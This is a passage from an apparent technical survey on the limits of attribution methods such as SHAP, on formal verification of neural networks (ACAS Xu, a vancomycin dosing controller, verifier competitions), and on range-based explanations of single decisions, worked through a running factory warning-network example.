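Bilodeau and colleagues proved that two appealing conditions make SHAP and integrated gradients worse at answering a common question, how the network would behave if one attribute were a little different. These methods are the usual candidates for the single right method because they satisfy both conditions. The first is completeness, which means that the shares assigned to the attributes add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. The second is linearity, which means that if the function is a sum of separate functions of one attribute each, every attribute gets the share it would receive from its own function alone.

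The reason is easiest to see with one attribute. Suppose two networks both give a score of 0 at the baseline a = 0 and 0.5 at the actual reading a = 0.5. In the first, the score rises steadily. In the second, it rises to 0.7 at a = 0.3 and is falling at a = 0.5. Completeness requires the share given to a to equal the change in score, which is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for both networks. But a slightly higher reading would raise the first network's score and lower the second's. Linearity extends this to networks with many attributes, because if a network uses only one of them, that attribute must get the same share as in the one-attribute case.

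The theorem concerns a person who sees only the attribution and has to choose between two descriptions of the network's behaviour near the input, for example "rising" and "falling". Her success has two parts, the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is present and the probability of recognising the second. For any method that is complete and linear, the two guaranteed probabilities add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. The proof needs two assumptions:

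- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. A single training record outside it is enough, as is an all-black picture.
- The network could have been any of a wide range of functions, including ones that combine either local behaviour with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and for them the attributions recover the model exactly.

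The theorem is about the worst network in that wide range, which training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For random models of the simple form c·xⁿ − x, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign in between a quarter and a half of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well attribution methods could tell whether raising an attribute would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the attribute at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

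These results undermine how some published research interprets Shapley values. In a study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took values close to zero to mean that an entry criterion made no difference to survival. But a criterion that matters a great deal can have a value of zero if its effects cancel out in the average.

### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Günther and colleagues ask the more general question of what someone learns from an explanation. Beforehand, she knows the output and perhaps something about the kind of function that produced it. Many functions fit that knowledge, and the explanation rules some of them out. They call an explanation informative if the set of remaining functions is less complex than the original set. Their measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the functions in a set can fit randomly assigned labels.

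The definition shows that faithfulness is not enough, because an "explanation" that merely repeats the output is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing. The definition also shows the problem with the gradient in the warning network. The simpler network, which lacks the second term, has the same score and gradient at a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. Someone who has only the score and gradient can't tell which network they came from, although only one of the two warns at a = 1.0 and b = 0.6.

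Whether an explanation is informative depends on what else is known about the function:

| Explanation | Not informative if the function could be | Informative if the function is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, any polynomial, or a straight line with tiny wiggles | linear, or a function whose slope is limited and changes only slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one per attribute | a decision tree of limited depth |
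| Weak counterfactual | any continuous function, or a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth, or a function of limited slope whose new score is also disclosed |
| Strong counterfactual | none of the classes above it | any continuous function, or a decision tree of any depth |

The proofs for gradients all use the same trick. If nothing limits how sharply a function can bend, someone can alter it in a tiny region around the input to produce any gradient, and leave it unchanged everywhere else. Limits on slope and bending prevent this. A strong counterfactual works without such limits because it covers a whole neighbourhood.

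The maker can also leave the function unchanged and add to the explanation a statement of how far it holds. In the warning network, the gradient is (1, 1) for all readings within a distance of 0.14 of the actual ones. A user who knows this radius can compute the score exactly inside it, and knows that a = 1.0 and b = 0.6 lies outside it. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with such a statement of local stability are informative for all differentiable functions with limited slope. A later section describes explanations that hold for whole ranges of inputs, which develop this idea further.

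Günther and colleagues argue that local explanation methods probe the function at inputs other than the one being explained, so their results must depend on what the function does there. This is their reply to the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, and that it is therefore unfair to expect information about the rest of the function. The injured worker's case supports them, because asking whether a correct reading from sensor b would have prevented the emergency stop means asking about an input that the network never received.

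These results have gaps. The SHAP results cover decision trees and similar functions but not neural networks. A network with a fixed number of weights also can't represent every differentiable function, so it may belong to a class simple enough for explanations to be informative. The definition only distinguishes some information from none, and Günther and colleagues don't know how low a function's curvature must be for its gradients to be useful in practice. They mention research showing that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature, which leaves some hope for explaining systems that interpret images from cameras and scanners. However, they consider current methods unsuitable for high-risk uses, including explanations under the EU's AI Act, unless they come with a statement about simplicity or stability.

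### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Alternative networks occur in practice as well as in proofs. Each time engineers repeat the training with different random numbers, they get a different network, often with almost the same accuracy. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed in only one source of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the examples, or the random switching-off of units during training. They then compared attributions for pairs of networks that had classified the same input the same way. Networks of similar accuracy could base the same answer on different attributes. For tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced agreement between attributions the most. For images, the source of randomness mattered less.

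The type of model can matter even more. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared SHAP values for pairs of models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, the rank correlation was below 0.5. SHAP values were mostly similar for models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but previous convictions rank first for the tree-based model and age ranks first for the linear one. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the mechanism it proposes is plausible, because a linear model can't represent how one attribute's effect depends on another.

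The two versions of the warning network differ in the same way. Both give a score of 0.4, but SHAP assigns −0.2 and 0.6 to the two readings in the original and 0.2 to each in the simpler version. Neither explanation is wrong, because the networks follow different rules. But it would be a mistake to treat either explanation as a fact about the machine, for example by concluding that reading b is the better sign of a coming fault.

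Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of attributes by overall importance can meet three requirements at once when the attributes are correlated:

- It is faithful if an attribute that is more important in a given model also ranks higher.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training might produce.
- It is complete if it has no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.

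The proof starts with two readings, a and b, that rise and fall together, so that training sometimes produces a network that relies more on a and sometimes one that relies more on b. A complete ranking must put one reading first, say a. A stable ranking must then put a first for both networks, which is unfaithful to the network that relies more on b. The proof requires only that both networks can occur. Caraker and colleagues argue that both will occur whenever training is random and treats correlated readings alike.

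The preprint also reports that attribute rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets, and that two interchangeable attributes swap places in up to half of all comparisons. It proposes averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie where the data can't distinguish two attributes. The preprint comes from independent researchers and misdescribes Bilodeau's theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both, but its central proof doesn't depend on that mistake.

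The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. An accident investigator is examining one network with fixed weights, so a ranking can be both faithful and complete because it doesn't need to fit other networks. The theorem matters when a manufacturer retrains a network every few months and expects last year's explanation to hold, or when someone reads a ranking as a list of what causes accidents or disease.

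### Hiding a factor on purpose

A dishonest operator can also exploit differences between models. To compute SHAP for the emergency stop, the software had to run the network at a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. If the machine never produces this pair, the operator can add a rule that changes the score there from −0.8 to 0.4 without changing any real decision. SHAP then gives reading a ½(0.4 − 0) + ½(0.4 − 0) = 0.4 and reading b exactly zero. The drifted sensor no longer appears in the explanation, although the warning still disappears if b is 0.5.

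Researchers have done this with larger models. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), reports that several teams have built models whose discrimination SHAP and LIME fail to reveal. These models discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that the explanation software generates. A related deception, called fairwashing, is to show auditors a second model that imitates the first but looks fair.

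Rawal and colleagues propose a check that avoids artificial inputs. It takes the attributes that an explanation ranks highest and measures how well they alone predict the network's output, using the most similar real cases. If a loan model relies on race but the explanation hides this by naming an irrelevant attribute, the prediction will be poor. The check detected every such concealment in their tests, but they were testing their own method against one type of attack. It also has trouble with correlated attributes, because when two attributes move together, either will predict the output, whichever one the network uses.

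An investigator who suspects manipulation is therefore better off with the network itself than with an explanation from its owner. She still has to check that it is the same network that was running at the time of the accident.

### Running the network again

The theorems limit what anyone can conclude from an attribution alone, but an attribution can still be a useful hint. Suppose an attribution for a chest X-ray highlights a hospital's watermark in the corner. Engineers can erase the watermark from a few hundred images and run the network again. If the outputs change, the network was using the watermark, whether or not the attribution was reliable. The tests by Bilodeau and colleagues give some reason to expect useful hints from gradients and LIME when the data are in tables, but little reason to expect them for single pixels. The section on medicine discusses whether such hints help doctors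 at work.

Some questions can be answered without attributions. If the factory kept the weights and the readings, someone can run the network again with the true value of b, 0.5, to find out whether it would have warned if the drifted sensor had been accurate. The warning disappears in that run, which settles a question that none of the six rows of attributions could.

Questions about a range take more runs. Testing whether the network would have warned at b = 0.8 whatever the value of a takes eleven runs, with a going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The score is 0 for the first three values and positive from 0.3 upwards, so the network would not have warned for every a. Ruling out a zero score between the tested values from 0.3 upwards requires knowing how fast the score can change. In this network it never changes by more than 2 for each unit of a. The scores at 0.3 and 0.4 are 0.1 and 0.2,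 so the score can't drop below 0.05 between them, and its lower bound is higher in the remaining gaps up to 1. The network therefore warns for every a from 0.3 to 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for random queries. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, an effect of a given size must extend over a minimum range of inputs, so enough queries will probably detect it. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, that small changes to a ten-pixel watermark alter the output by more than 1%. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Eleven values for each of ten readings already make about 26 billion combinations, and a camera image has far more than ten pixels.

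## Proving how a network behaves over a range of inputs

Testing inputs one at a time can show how a network behaves over a whole range only when the inputs have very few attributes. Verification software instead calculates with entire sets of inputs. The user specifies which inputs to consider (the precondition) and what condition their outputs must meet (the postcondition). Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the verification task as showing that every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition.

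The inputs usually form a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each attribute. For the warning network, the box might contain every pair of readings with a between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.7 and 0.9, and the postcondition might be that the score is above 0. The software returns a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time without an answer. A counterexample is an input in the box that breaks the postcondition, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A method is sound if it reports a proof only when the postcondition holds for every input in the box. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time.

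### How the software bounds an output

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, replaces every number in the calculation with a range. If both readings can move by 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and b lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Then a + b − 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The difference a − b lies between −0.4 and 0, so the second unit stays at zero. The score is therefore between 0.2 and 0.6, and the network gives a warning for every pair of readings in the box.

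If the readings can move by 0.15, intervals no longer give a proof. The first term can be as low as 0.1 and a − b can be as high as 0.1, so the lower bound on the score is 0.1 − 2 · 0.1 = −0.1. No pair of readings produces this score, because a would have to be 0.45 in the first term and 0.75 in the second. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) calls this the dependency problem, which arises because interval arithmetic ignores that different units receive the same inputs.

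Linear bounds keep track of part of this dependence. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then max(0, z) never exceeds the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the ±0.15 box, a − b lies between −0.5 and 0.1, so max(0, a − b) is at most (a − b + 0.5)/6. Putting this into the formula for the score gives

s ≥ (2/3)a + (4/3)b − 7/6.

The right-hand side is lowest at a = 0.45 and b = 0.65, where it is exactly 0. That is better than −0.1 but still not a proof, because the network warns only when the score is above 0.

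Splitting the problem into cases removes the remaining error. Where a is at most b, the second unit is off and the score is a + b − 1, which is at least 0.1. Where a is larger than b, the score is 3b − a − 1, which is at least 3 · 0.65 − 0.75 − 1 = 0.2. The score is positive in both cases, so the network warns throughout the ±0.15 box, and its lowest score there is 0.1. Larger networks need many such splits. In a procedure called branch and bound, the software computes bounds for each case and splits the cases it has not yet proved.

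It can also split the box itself, as Wang and colleagues' verifier ReluVal does. Halving the range of a at 0.6 is enough here. Plain intervals then give a lower bound of 0.1 in the lower half and 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 in the upper half. ReluVal uses gradients to choose which attribute to halve next, and it checks whether the midpoint of each piece is a counterexample.

A mixed-integer program is an exact encoding of the network for general-purpose optimisation software. It represents each undecided unit by an extra variable r that must be 0 or 1. For t = max(0, a − b) in the ±0.15 box, the conditions are:

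- t ≥ 0 and t ≥ a − b
- t ≤ 0.1 · r
- t ≤ a − b + 0.5 · (1 − r)

These conditions force t to be 0 if r is 0, and to equal a − b if r is 1. The optimiser then finds that the lowest value of a + b − 1 − 2t is 0.1. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) reduce the work by combining this method with a search that needs less computation. To find the highest possible output, their program follows gradients upwards until the output stops rising, then uses the mixed-integer program to check whether any input in the box does better by more than a small tolerance. If one does, the search continues from there. Otherwise, the program has certified the maximum.

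The optimiser can also find the smallest change that cancels the warning, which is 0.2 if the size of a change is the larger of the movements in a and b. The score is exactly 0 at two such points, a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, and a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. The warning therefore holds for every symmetric range smaller than ±0.2, but the methods that need less computation can't prove this all the way up to that limit.

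| Method | Guaranteed lowest score at ±0.1 | Guaranteed lowest score at ±0.15 | Proves the warning for ranges below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.2 | −0.1 | about ±0.133 |
| Linear bounds | 0.2 | 0 | ±0.15 |
| Splitting on whether a exceeds b, or a mixed-integer program | 0.2 | 0.1 | ±0.2 |

After an accident, a result like this can let an investigator rule out sensor error as the reason for the warning. If both sensors were accurate to within 0.15, the network would also have warned at the true readings. In the worker's case, sensor b was wrong by 0.3, so the proof doesn't apply.

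### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 neural networks, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues partly verified in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers of fifty. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles that describe the intruder's position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

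Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues point out in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) that a distance or a speed has a physical meaning, which makes such properties easier to write for sensor readings than for pixels. They also note that the rule for a close intruder only forbids "clear of conflict" and leaves the choice of turn open. The proof therefore rules out one dangerous mistake but does not show that the turn is the best one, or even that it avoids the collision.

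Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, searches for a counterexample and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to. Wang and colleagues later compared it with ReluVal on 15 properties, ten of them from the original work. For one property, checked on all 45 networks, Reluplex ran for more than five days without a complete answer, while ReluVal took about four hours. For another, checked on a single network, Reluplex took 61 hours and ReluVal took 47 seconds. For a third, checked on 34 networks, Reluplex took 34 hours and ReluVal took 33. All these networks are the same size, so size alone doesn't determine how long a proof takes.

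The networks also violated some of the properties. ReluVal found a violation in all 40 cases known to contain one. A standard attack, which searches for violations by following gradients from random starting points, found one in 24 cases when it used 50 starting points and in 6 when it used 10. Engineers who relied on this attack alone would have approved many networks that violate a required property.

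ReluVal can also show where the violations lie. In one test, Wang and colleagues held the angles and speeds fixed and required a strong right turn for every distance value from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal proved that the network gives this advice up to about 6,402 and found violations beyond that. A designer could then restrict the network to the shorter distances. The violations aren't necessarily dangerous, since a gentler turn may be safe when the intruder is far away. Someone who knows aviation has to decide whether the requirement was right.

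All these proofs concern a single piece of advice. In flight, the aircraft turns, the sensors produce new readings, and the network advises again. Safe advice at each step doesn't guarantee a safe flight. To prove that the whole flight is safe, engineers also need a model of how the aircraft moves. Sasaki and colleagues report on a 2026 competition for systems with this kind of feedback, and distinguish its task from that of the main verification competition, which covers only the network.

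### A dosing controller that must stay below a limit

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, prove a property over unlimited time for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too little of the drug leaves the infection untreated, and too much can damage the kidneys, which a clinical study that they cite found in nearly a third of patients. Their network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and chooses a dose every 12 hours from five attributes:

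| Attribute | Range covered by the proof |
|---|---|
| Drug concentration in the blood | 0 to the safety limit |
| Body temperature | 36.5 to 40 °C |
| White blood cell count | 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre |
| Age | 18 to 89 years |
| Weight | 50 to 100 kg |

Verification software can't follow a patient through an endless series of doses, so Sirman and colleagues looked for a condition on a single dose that would be enough. In their model of the body, one dose D raises the concentration to a peak and then wears off. After a time t, it contributes

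C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which the body removes it, and V is the volume in which it spreads. The peak comes at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and its height is a fixed multiple m of the dose. If the current concentration is c and the network chooses the dose f(c), the condition is

c + m · f(c) ≤ safety limit.

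For example, if the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 12, the dose may add at most 8 at its peak. By the time of the next dose, all the earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall. The next decision therefore starts from a concentration below the limit, and the same condition keeps the concentration there. This argument holds for any number of doses, as long as the interval between them is at least the time a dose takes to peak.

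The condition suits a network verifier because it contains the dose only in a simple sum. Sirman and colleagues used a verifier called Marabou to check the condition for every patient in the ranges above. They then used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, to confirm that the condition for one dose implies safety for all the doses.

The result applies to a model of the body that treats a patient as a single well-mixed volume and assumes that the drug is taken by mouth. The proof uses fixed absorption and removal rates, so it doesn't cover a patient whose kidneys remove the drug more slowly than assumed. The training data came from a simulation of 50 patients, and Sirman and colleagues didn't evaluate how well the network doses. A network that gave almost no drug would pass the same check and leave the infection untreated.

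The proof also depends on steps that nobody has checked independently. The Rocq proof assumes that Marabou's result is correct, so an error in Marabou or in the software that connects the two could make the final theorem worthless. Because of a restriction in Marabou, the team also used a slightly different condition for concentrations within 1% of the limit, which requires the dose to be smaller than a tiny amount that they count as zero.

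### Why some proofs never finish

Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known method for such problems takes exponentially growing time in the worst case. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network can be on or off in up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can still work because many units stay either on or off throughout a given box of inputs, which rules out most of these combinations. A wider box leaves more units undecided, so proofs that cover more inputs tend to be harder to obtain.

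No single network size marks the limit of what can be proved. In 2017, Dutta and colleagues handled some networks with as many as 1,500 units, but their method worked consistently only up to about 100 units for densely connected random networks and 250 for sparse ones. Sirman and colleagues cite 68 million units for Marabou. These sizes are comparable only if the input ranges and the properties being proved are also similar.

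Engineers can also train networks that are easier to verify. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, studied networks that classify the state of an electricity grid as safe or unsafe. One network had 400 ReLU units and 17 inputs, and a mixed-integer program running on a laptop hadn't solved the verification problem after 50 minutes. They then set the smallest 80% of the weights to zero and retrained the rest. The new network was no less accurate on the test cases, and the same problem took 22 seconds to solve.

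Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The verifier α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines linear bounds, computed quickly on graphics processors, with branch and bound. The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, alongside much larger image classifiers.

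The scoring strongly discourages false proofs. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems receives 100. A tool can therefore score 100 on a set while leaving most of its problems unsolved, so a high ranking isn't evidence that today's verifiers can handle a particular car or scanner. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

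### The network in the proof and the network in the machine

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so two programs that implement the same formula with the same weights can get different results if they do the operations in a different order. At a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the warning network's exact score is 0, so it shouldn't warn. With ordinary 64-bit numbers, a program that adds a and b before subtracting 1 gets 0. A program that subtracts 1 from b and then adds a gets about 0.00000000000000003, which is above 0, so the network warns.

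Rounding errors have also caused verifiers to give wrong results. Wang and colleagues found that Reluplex had reported violations in two ACAS Xu networks that contained none. ReluVal avoids such mistakes by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so its ranges may be slightly too wide but never too narrow.

The competition had a related problem in earlier years, when the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount. One tool could therefore correctly prove a property while another received credit for a violation of it. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the limits, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. An output that misses the required violation by at most 0.0001 still earns points but can't be used to reject another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues say this makes the results repeatable,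 but very close cases could still give different results on another system.

A manufacturer can allow for rounding by proving that the property holds with a margin. In the ±0.15 box, the warning network's score is at least 0.1, far more than rounding could remove from such a short calculation. For a box just below ±0.2, the margin almost disappears. The manufacturer also has to check that the proof covers any steps that prepare the input. Sirman and colleagues, for instance, included the rescaling of the patient's readings, so their limits apply to actual temperatures and weights. Retraining changes the network's parameters, so the manufacturer then has to redo the proof.

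### Boxes around images

An engineer would like to prove that a camera network outputs "pedestrian" for every image that contains one, but no set of limits on pixel brightness describes those images. Engineers therefore usually start with one correctly labelled image and try to prove that the network's label stays the same when each pixel changes by a small amount, a property called local robustness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show why this matters with a dashboard image in which turning a single pixel green changes a network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one.

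Wang and colleagues used the verifier ReluVal to try to prove local robustness for a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 784 input pixels and two hidden layers of 512 units. Of 1,000 test images, ReluVal proved robustness for 956 when every pixel could change by one step of brightness and for 721 when it could change by two. The share fell quickly with larger changes, and more attempts ran out of time. A missing proof can therefore mean either that a small change makes the network misclassify the image or that the verifier needed more time.

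Even a complete set of these proofs would cover little of what a camera sees. When a pedestrian moves slightly or a cloud passes, many pixels change by far more than two steps. Wang and colleagues mention research in which changes in lighting, small obstructions and rotations fooled image networks, and a narrow box around each pixel contains hardly any such changes. An investigator would need the exact image from the accident to check whether it fell inside a box that the manufacturer had verified.

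### An unchanged decision can still be wrong

The proof for the warning network holds whether or not the machine is about to fail. If the machine is sound, the network gives a false alarm at every point of the ±0.15 box. Proving that a decision stays the same therefore does not prove that it is correct. Proving correctness requires a specification, an independent statement of the right output for every input in the box. The explanations built from ranges in the next section depend on proving that a decision stays the same.

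A change of decision can be correct. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis classified a state of the grid as safe if the grid would still work after the failure of any one of certain lines. When a small change in the inputs turned a network's answer from "safe" to "unsafe", they ran the conventional calculation and often found that the grid had really crossed its limit. For one small grid, they found 1,152 changes of decision that were errors and added these to the training data. After retraining, accuracy on the test cases rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

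Their study includes a proof that covers wrong answers. Starting from a state with no generation or load, they allowed every input to rise by the same share of its full range and calculated how far the network would continue to classify the grid as safe. For the network with 80% of its weights removed, the limit was 32.7%. According to the conventional calculation, the grid is safe only up to 31.7%. The optimiser had correctly proved what the network does, but the proved region includes states in which the failure of one line would overload the grid.

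Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis suggest that an operator could use a network only in the ranges where its results are provably accurate. Their proposal is based on simulated data, and they don't report that any operator has adopted it. It would require two proofs for each range, one about the network and one about the grid, and a monitor that checks each input during use.

They could supply both for some "unsafe" answers. Near full generation and load, they used their equations to prove that no safe state exists within 53.7% of the starting point. They also proved that the networks answer "unsafe" throughout a smaller region inside that one, so every answer in the smaller region is correct. But they couldn't give a complete proof for "safe" answers, which an operator would most want to rely on. Their method can't prove in the same way that a whole region is safe, so they estimated the 31.7%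 limit from a very large number of sampled states.

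## Explaining one decision by the input ranges that leave it unchanged

A verifier usually starts from a box of inputs that an engineer has chosen and tries to prove that the decision is the same throughout it. Researchers have reversed this procedure to explain single decisions. They start from one input, and the software searches for a box around it in which the decision can't change. The limits of the box are the explanation, for example "the network warned because b was at least 0.8 and a was above 0.2". Günther and colleagues found that a gradient becomes informative when it comes with a statement of how far it holds, and an explanation made of ranges consists entirely of such a statement.

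### Fixing some attributes and freeing the rest

Suppose a network κ gives the decision c for the input v = (v₁, …, vₙ). A set S of attributes is a sufficient reason if holding them at their actual values guarantees the decision:

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

The set of all attributes always passes this test, so people look for a minimal set, one that loses the guarantee if any attribute is removed. Many papers call a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation.

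Such a rule covers few inputs, because every attribute in it must have exactly its recorded value. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, therefore replace each value vᵢ with a set Eᵢ that contains it:

for every input x: if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

Each Eᵢ has to be as large as possible, so adding anything to it while the other sets stay the same would break the guarantee. Eᵢ is a range for a number and a list for a category. In one of the paper's examples, a short list of rules classifies a young driver with a red car as an accident risk. The inflated explanation is that the driver is either young or a senior, and the car is red, blue, green or black.

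The software finds an inflated explanation in two stages. In the first, it lets each attribute in turn take any value and uses a verifier to check whether the decision can now change. If it can't, the software drops the attribute from the explanation and leaves it free for the rest of the search. One pass is enough, because an attribute that is needed when few others are free is also needed when more are free. In the second stage, the software widens the range of each remaining attribute in turn as long as the guarantee holds.

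Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for student grades. The final score is either 0.3 · quiz + 0.6 · exam + 0.1 · homework or the mark for an optional project, whichever is higher, and a score from 7 to just under 9 is a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project gets a B. The explanation is that the quiz mark lies between 0 and 6.6 and the project mark between 7 and 8.8. With quiz and project marks in those ranges, the student gets a B whatever the exam mark. The explanation therefore omits the exam even though it has the largest weight in the formula, which shows that a sufficient reason is not a list of the most important attributes.

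### Two true rules for one warning

At a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the explanation of the warning network's decision must include both readings. If a falls to 0 and b stays at 0.8, the score is 0. If b falls to 0 and a stays at 0.6, the score is −1.2. The remaining step is to widen the range for each reading.

Suppose the software widens the range of a first. With b at 0.8, the network warns for every a above 0.2. The software then widens the range of b, which can extend up to 1 but not below 0.8, because a may now be just above 0.2 and the two readings must add up to more than 1. The resulting rule is "a above 0.2 and b at least 0.8", and it covers 16% of all possible pairs of readings.

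If the software widens b first, it holds a at 0.6 and finds that the network warns for every b above about 0.533. It then can't raise a above 0.6, because the second term of the score would cancel the warning at the lowest values of b, and it can't lower a below 0.467, because the sum would no longer exceed 1 at those values. The resulting rule, "a between 0.467 and 0.6 and b above 0.533", covers about 6%.

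Both rules are true, and in each, neither range can be widened without narrowing the other. But they give different impressions of the same warning. With a at 0.6, b would have had to fall to about 0.533 to prevent the warning. Someone who sees only the first rule might think a slightly lower b would have been enough, but the limit is 0.8 only because the rule also covers much lower values of a. Someone who sees only the second might wrongly think a slightly higher a would have prevented the warning. A factory owner and an injured worker could each choose the rule that suits them better.

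### Onestep and Twostep

Izza and colleagues tested their method on random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, not on neural networks. Over 38 datasets, an explanation took 7.11 seconds on average and 144 seconds at most. The simplest version of their method moves each limit outwards in small steps and checks the guarantee after each one. In the warning network, finding the lower limit of a in steps of 0.01 takes forty checks. Steps of 0.15 need only three checks but stop at 0.3, missing the values between 0.2 and 0.3. Izza and colleagues mention binary search as a faster alternative.

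*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) presents Onestep, a method that avoids the steps. It encodes the network as a mixed-integer program and uses an optimiser to find the nearest value at which the decision can change. For the lower limit of *a*, that value is 0.2, so the range begins just above it.

Onestep can still widen the range of the first attribute so far that later ones have no room to widen, as happened with the lower limit of b. In a wine classifier, the range for one group of chemicals ran from 0.34 to 0.34. Twostep, the second method, first widens each range by a chosen share p of the available distance, then goes through the attributes again and widens each range as far as possible. With p = 0.5 and a widened first, the first round gives a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for a. The lower limit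 of b could then fall to 0.6, so it moves half of that distance, to 0.7. In the second round, the range for a widens to everything above 0.3, and the range for b to everything from 0.7 upwards.

| Procedure for the warning network | Range of a | Range of b | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onestep, a first | above 0.2 | 0.8 or more | 16% |
| Onestep, b first | 0.467 to 0.6 | above 0.533 | 6% |
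| Twostep, a first | above 0.3 | 0.7 or more | 21% |
| Twostep, b first | 0.4 to 0.8 | above 0.6 | 16% |
| Largest possible box | 0.333 or more | above 0.667 | 22% |

Twostep gives wider rules here, but the order still matters.

Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 datasets. Their neural networks had one hidden layer with as many units as the dataset had attributes (4 to 34), and an explanation took between 0.14 and 4.95 seconds. They measured coverage, the number of records in the dataset that fall inside an explanation's ranges. The table shows some of the neural network results for p = 0.25.

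| Dataset | Attributes | Records | Coverage, Onestep | Coverage, Twostep | Seconds, Onestep | Seconds, Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 4 | 748 | 149.55 | 157.78 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 25.15 | 33.34 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 768 | 7.42 | 8.90 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 1.46 | 2.52 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
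| Parkinson's disease | 22 | 195 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 1.31 |
| Radar signals | 34 | 351 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.94 | 4.02 |

The paper's main result is that Twostep covers up to 72.60% more records than Onestep but takes 55.65% more time. Both numbers come from the glass samples, where the average explanation covered 1.46 records with Onestep and 2.52 with Twostep. On four of the 12 datasets, Twostep brought no gain at this setting. For blood donation, Twostep's explanation covered more records than Onestep's in 246 cases and fewer in 99.

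The low coverage in the lower rows of the table matters more than the comparison. In all five datasets with 13 or more attributes, the average explanation covered at most 1.07 records, including the record being explained. The rules were true but applied to almost no other records. This is partly because each added range can exclude more records. If a rule has 30 ranges and each independently admits 90% of the records, only about 4% meet all 30. Rocha Filho and colleagues name the loss of coverage in larger datasets as a clear limitation of both methods.

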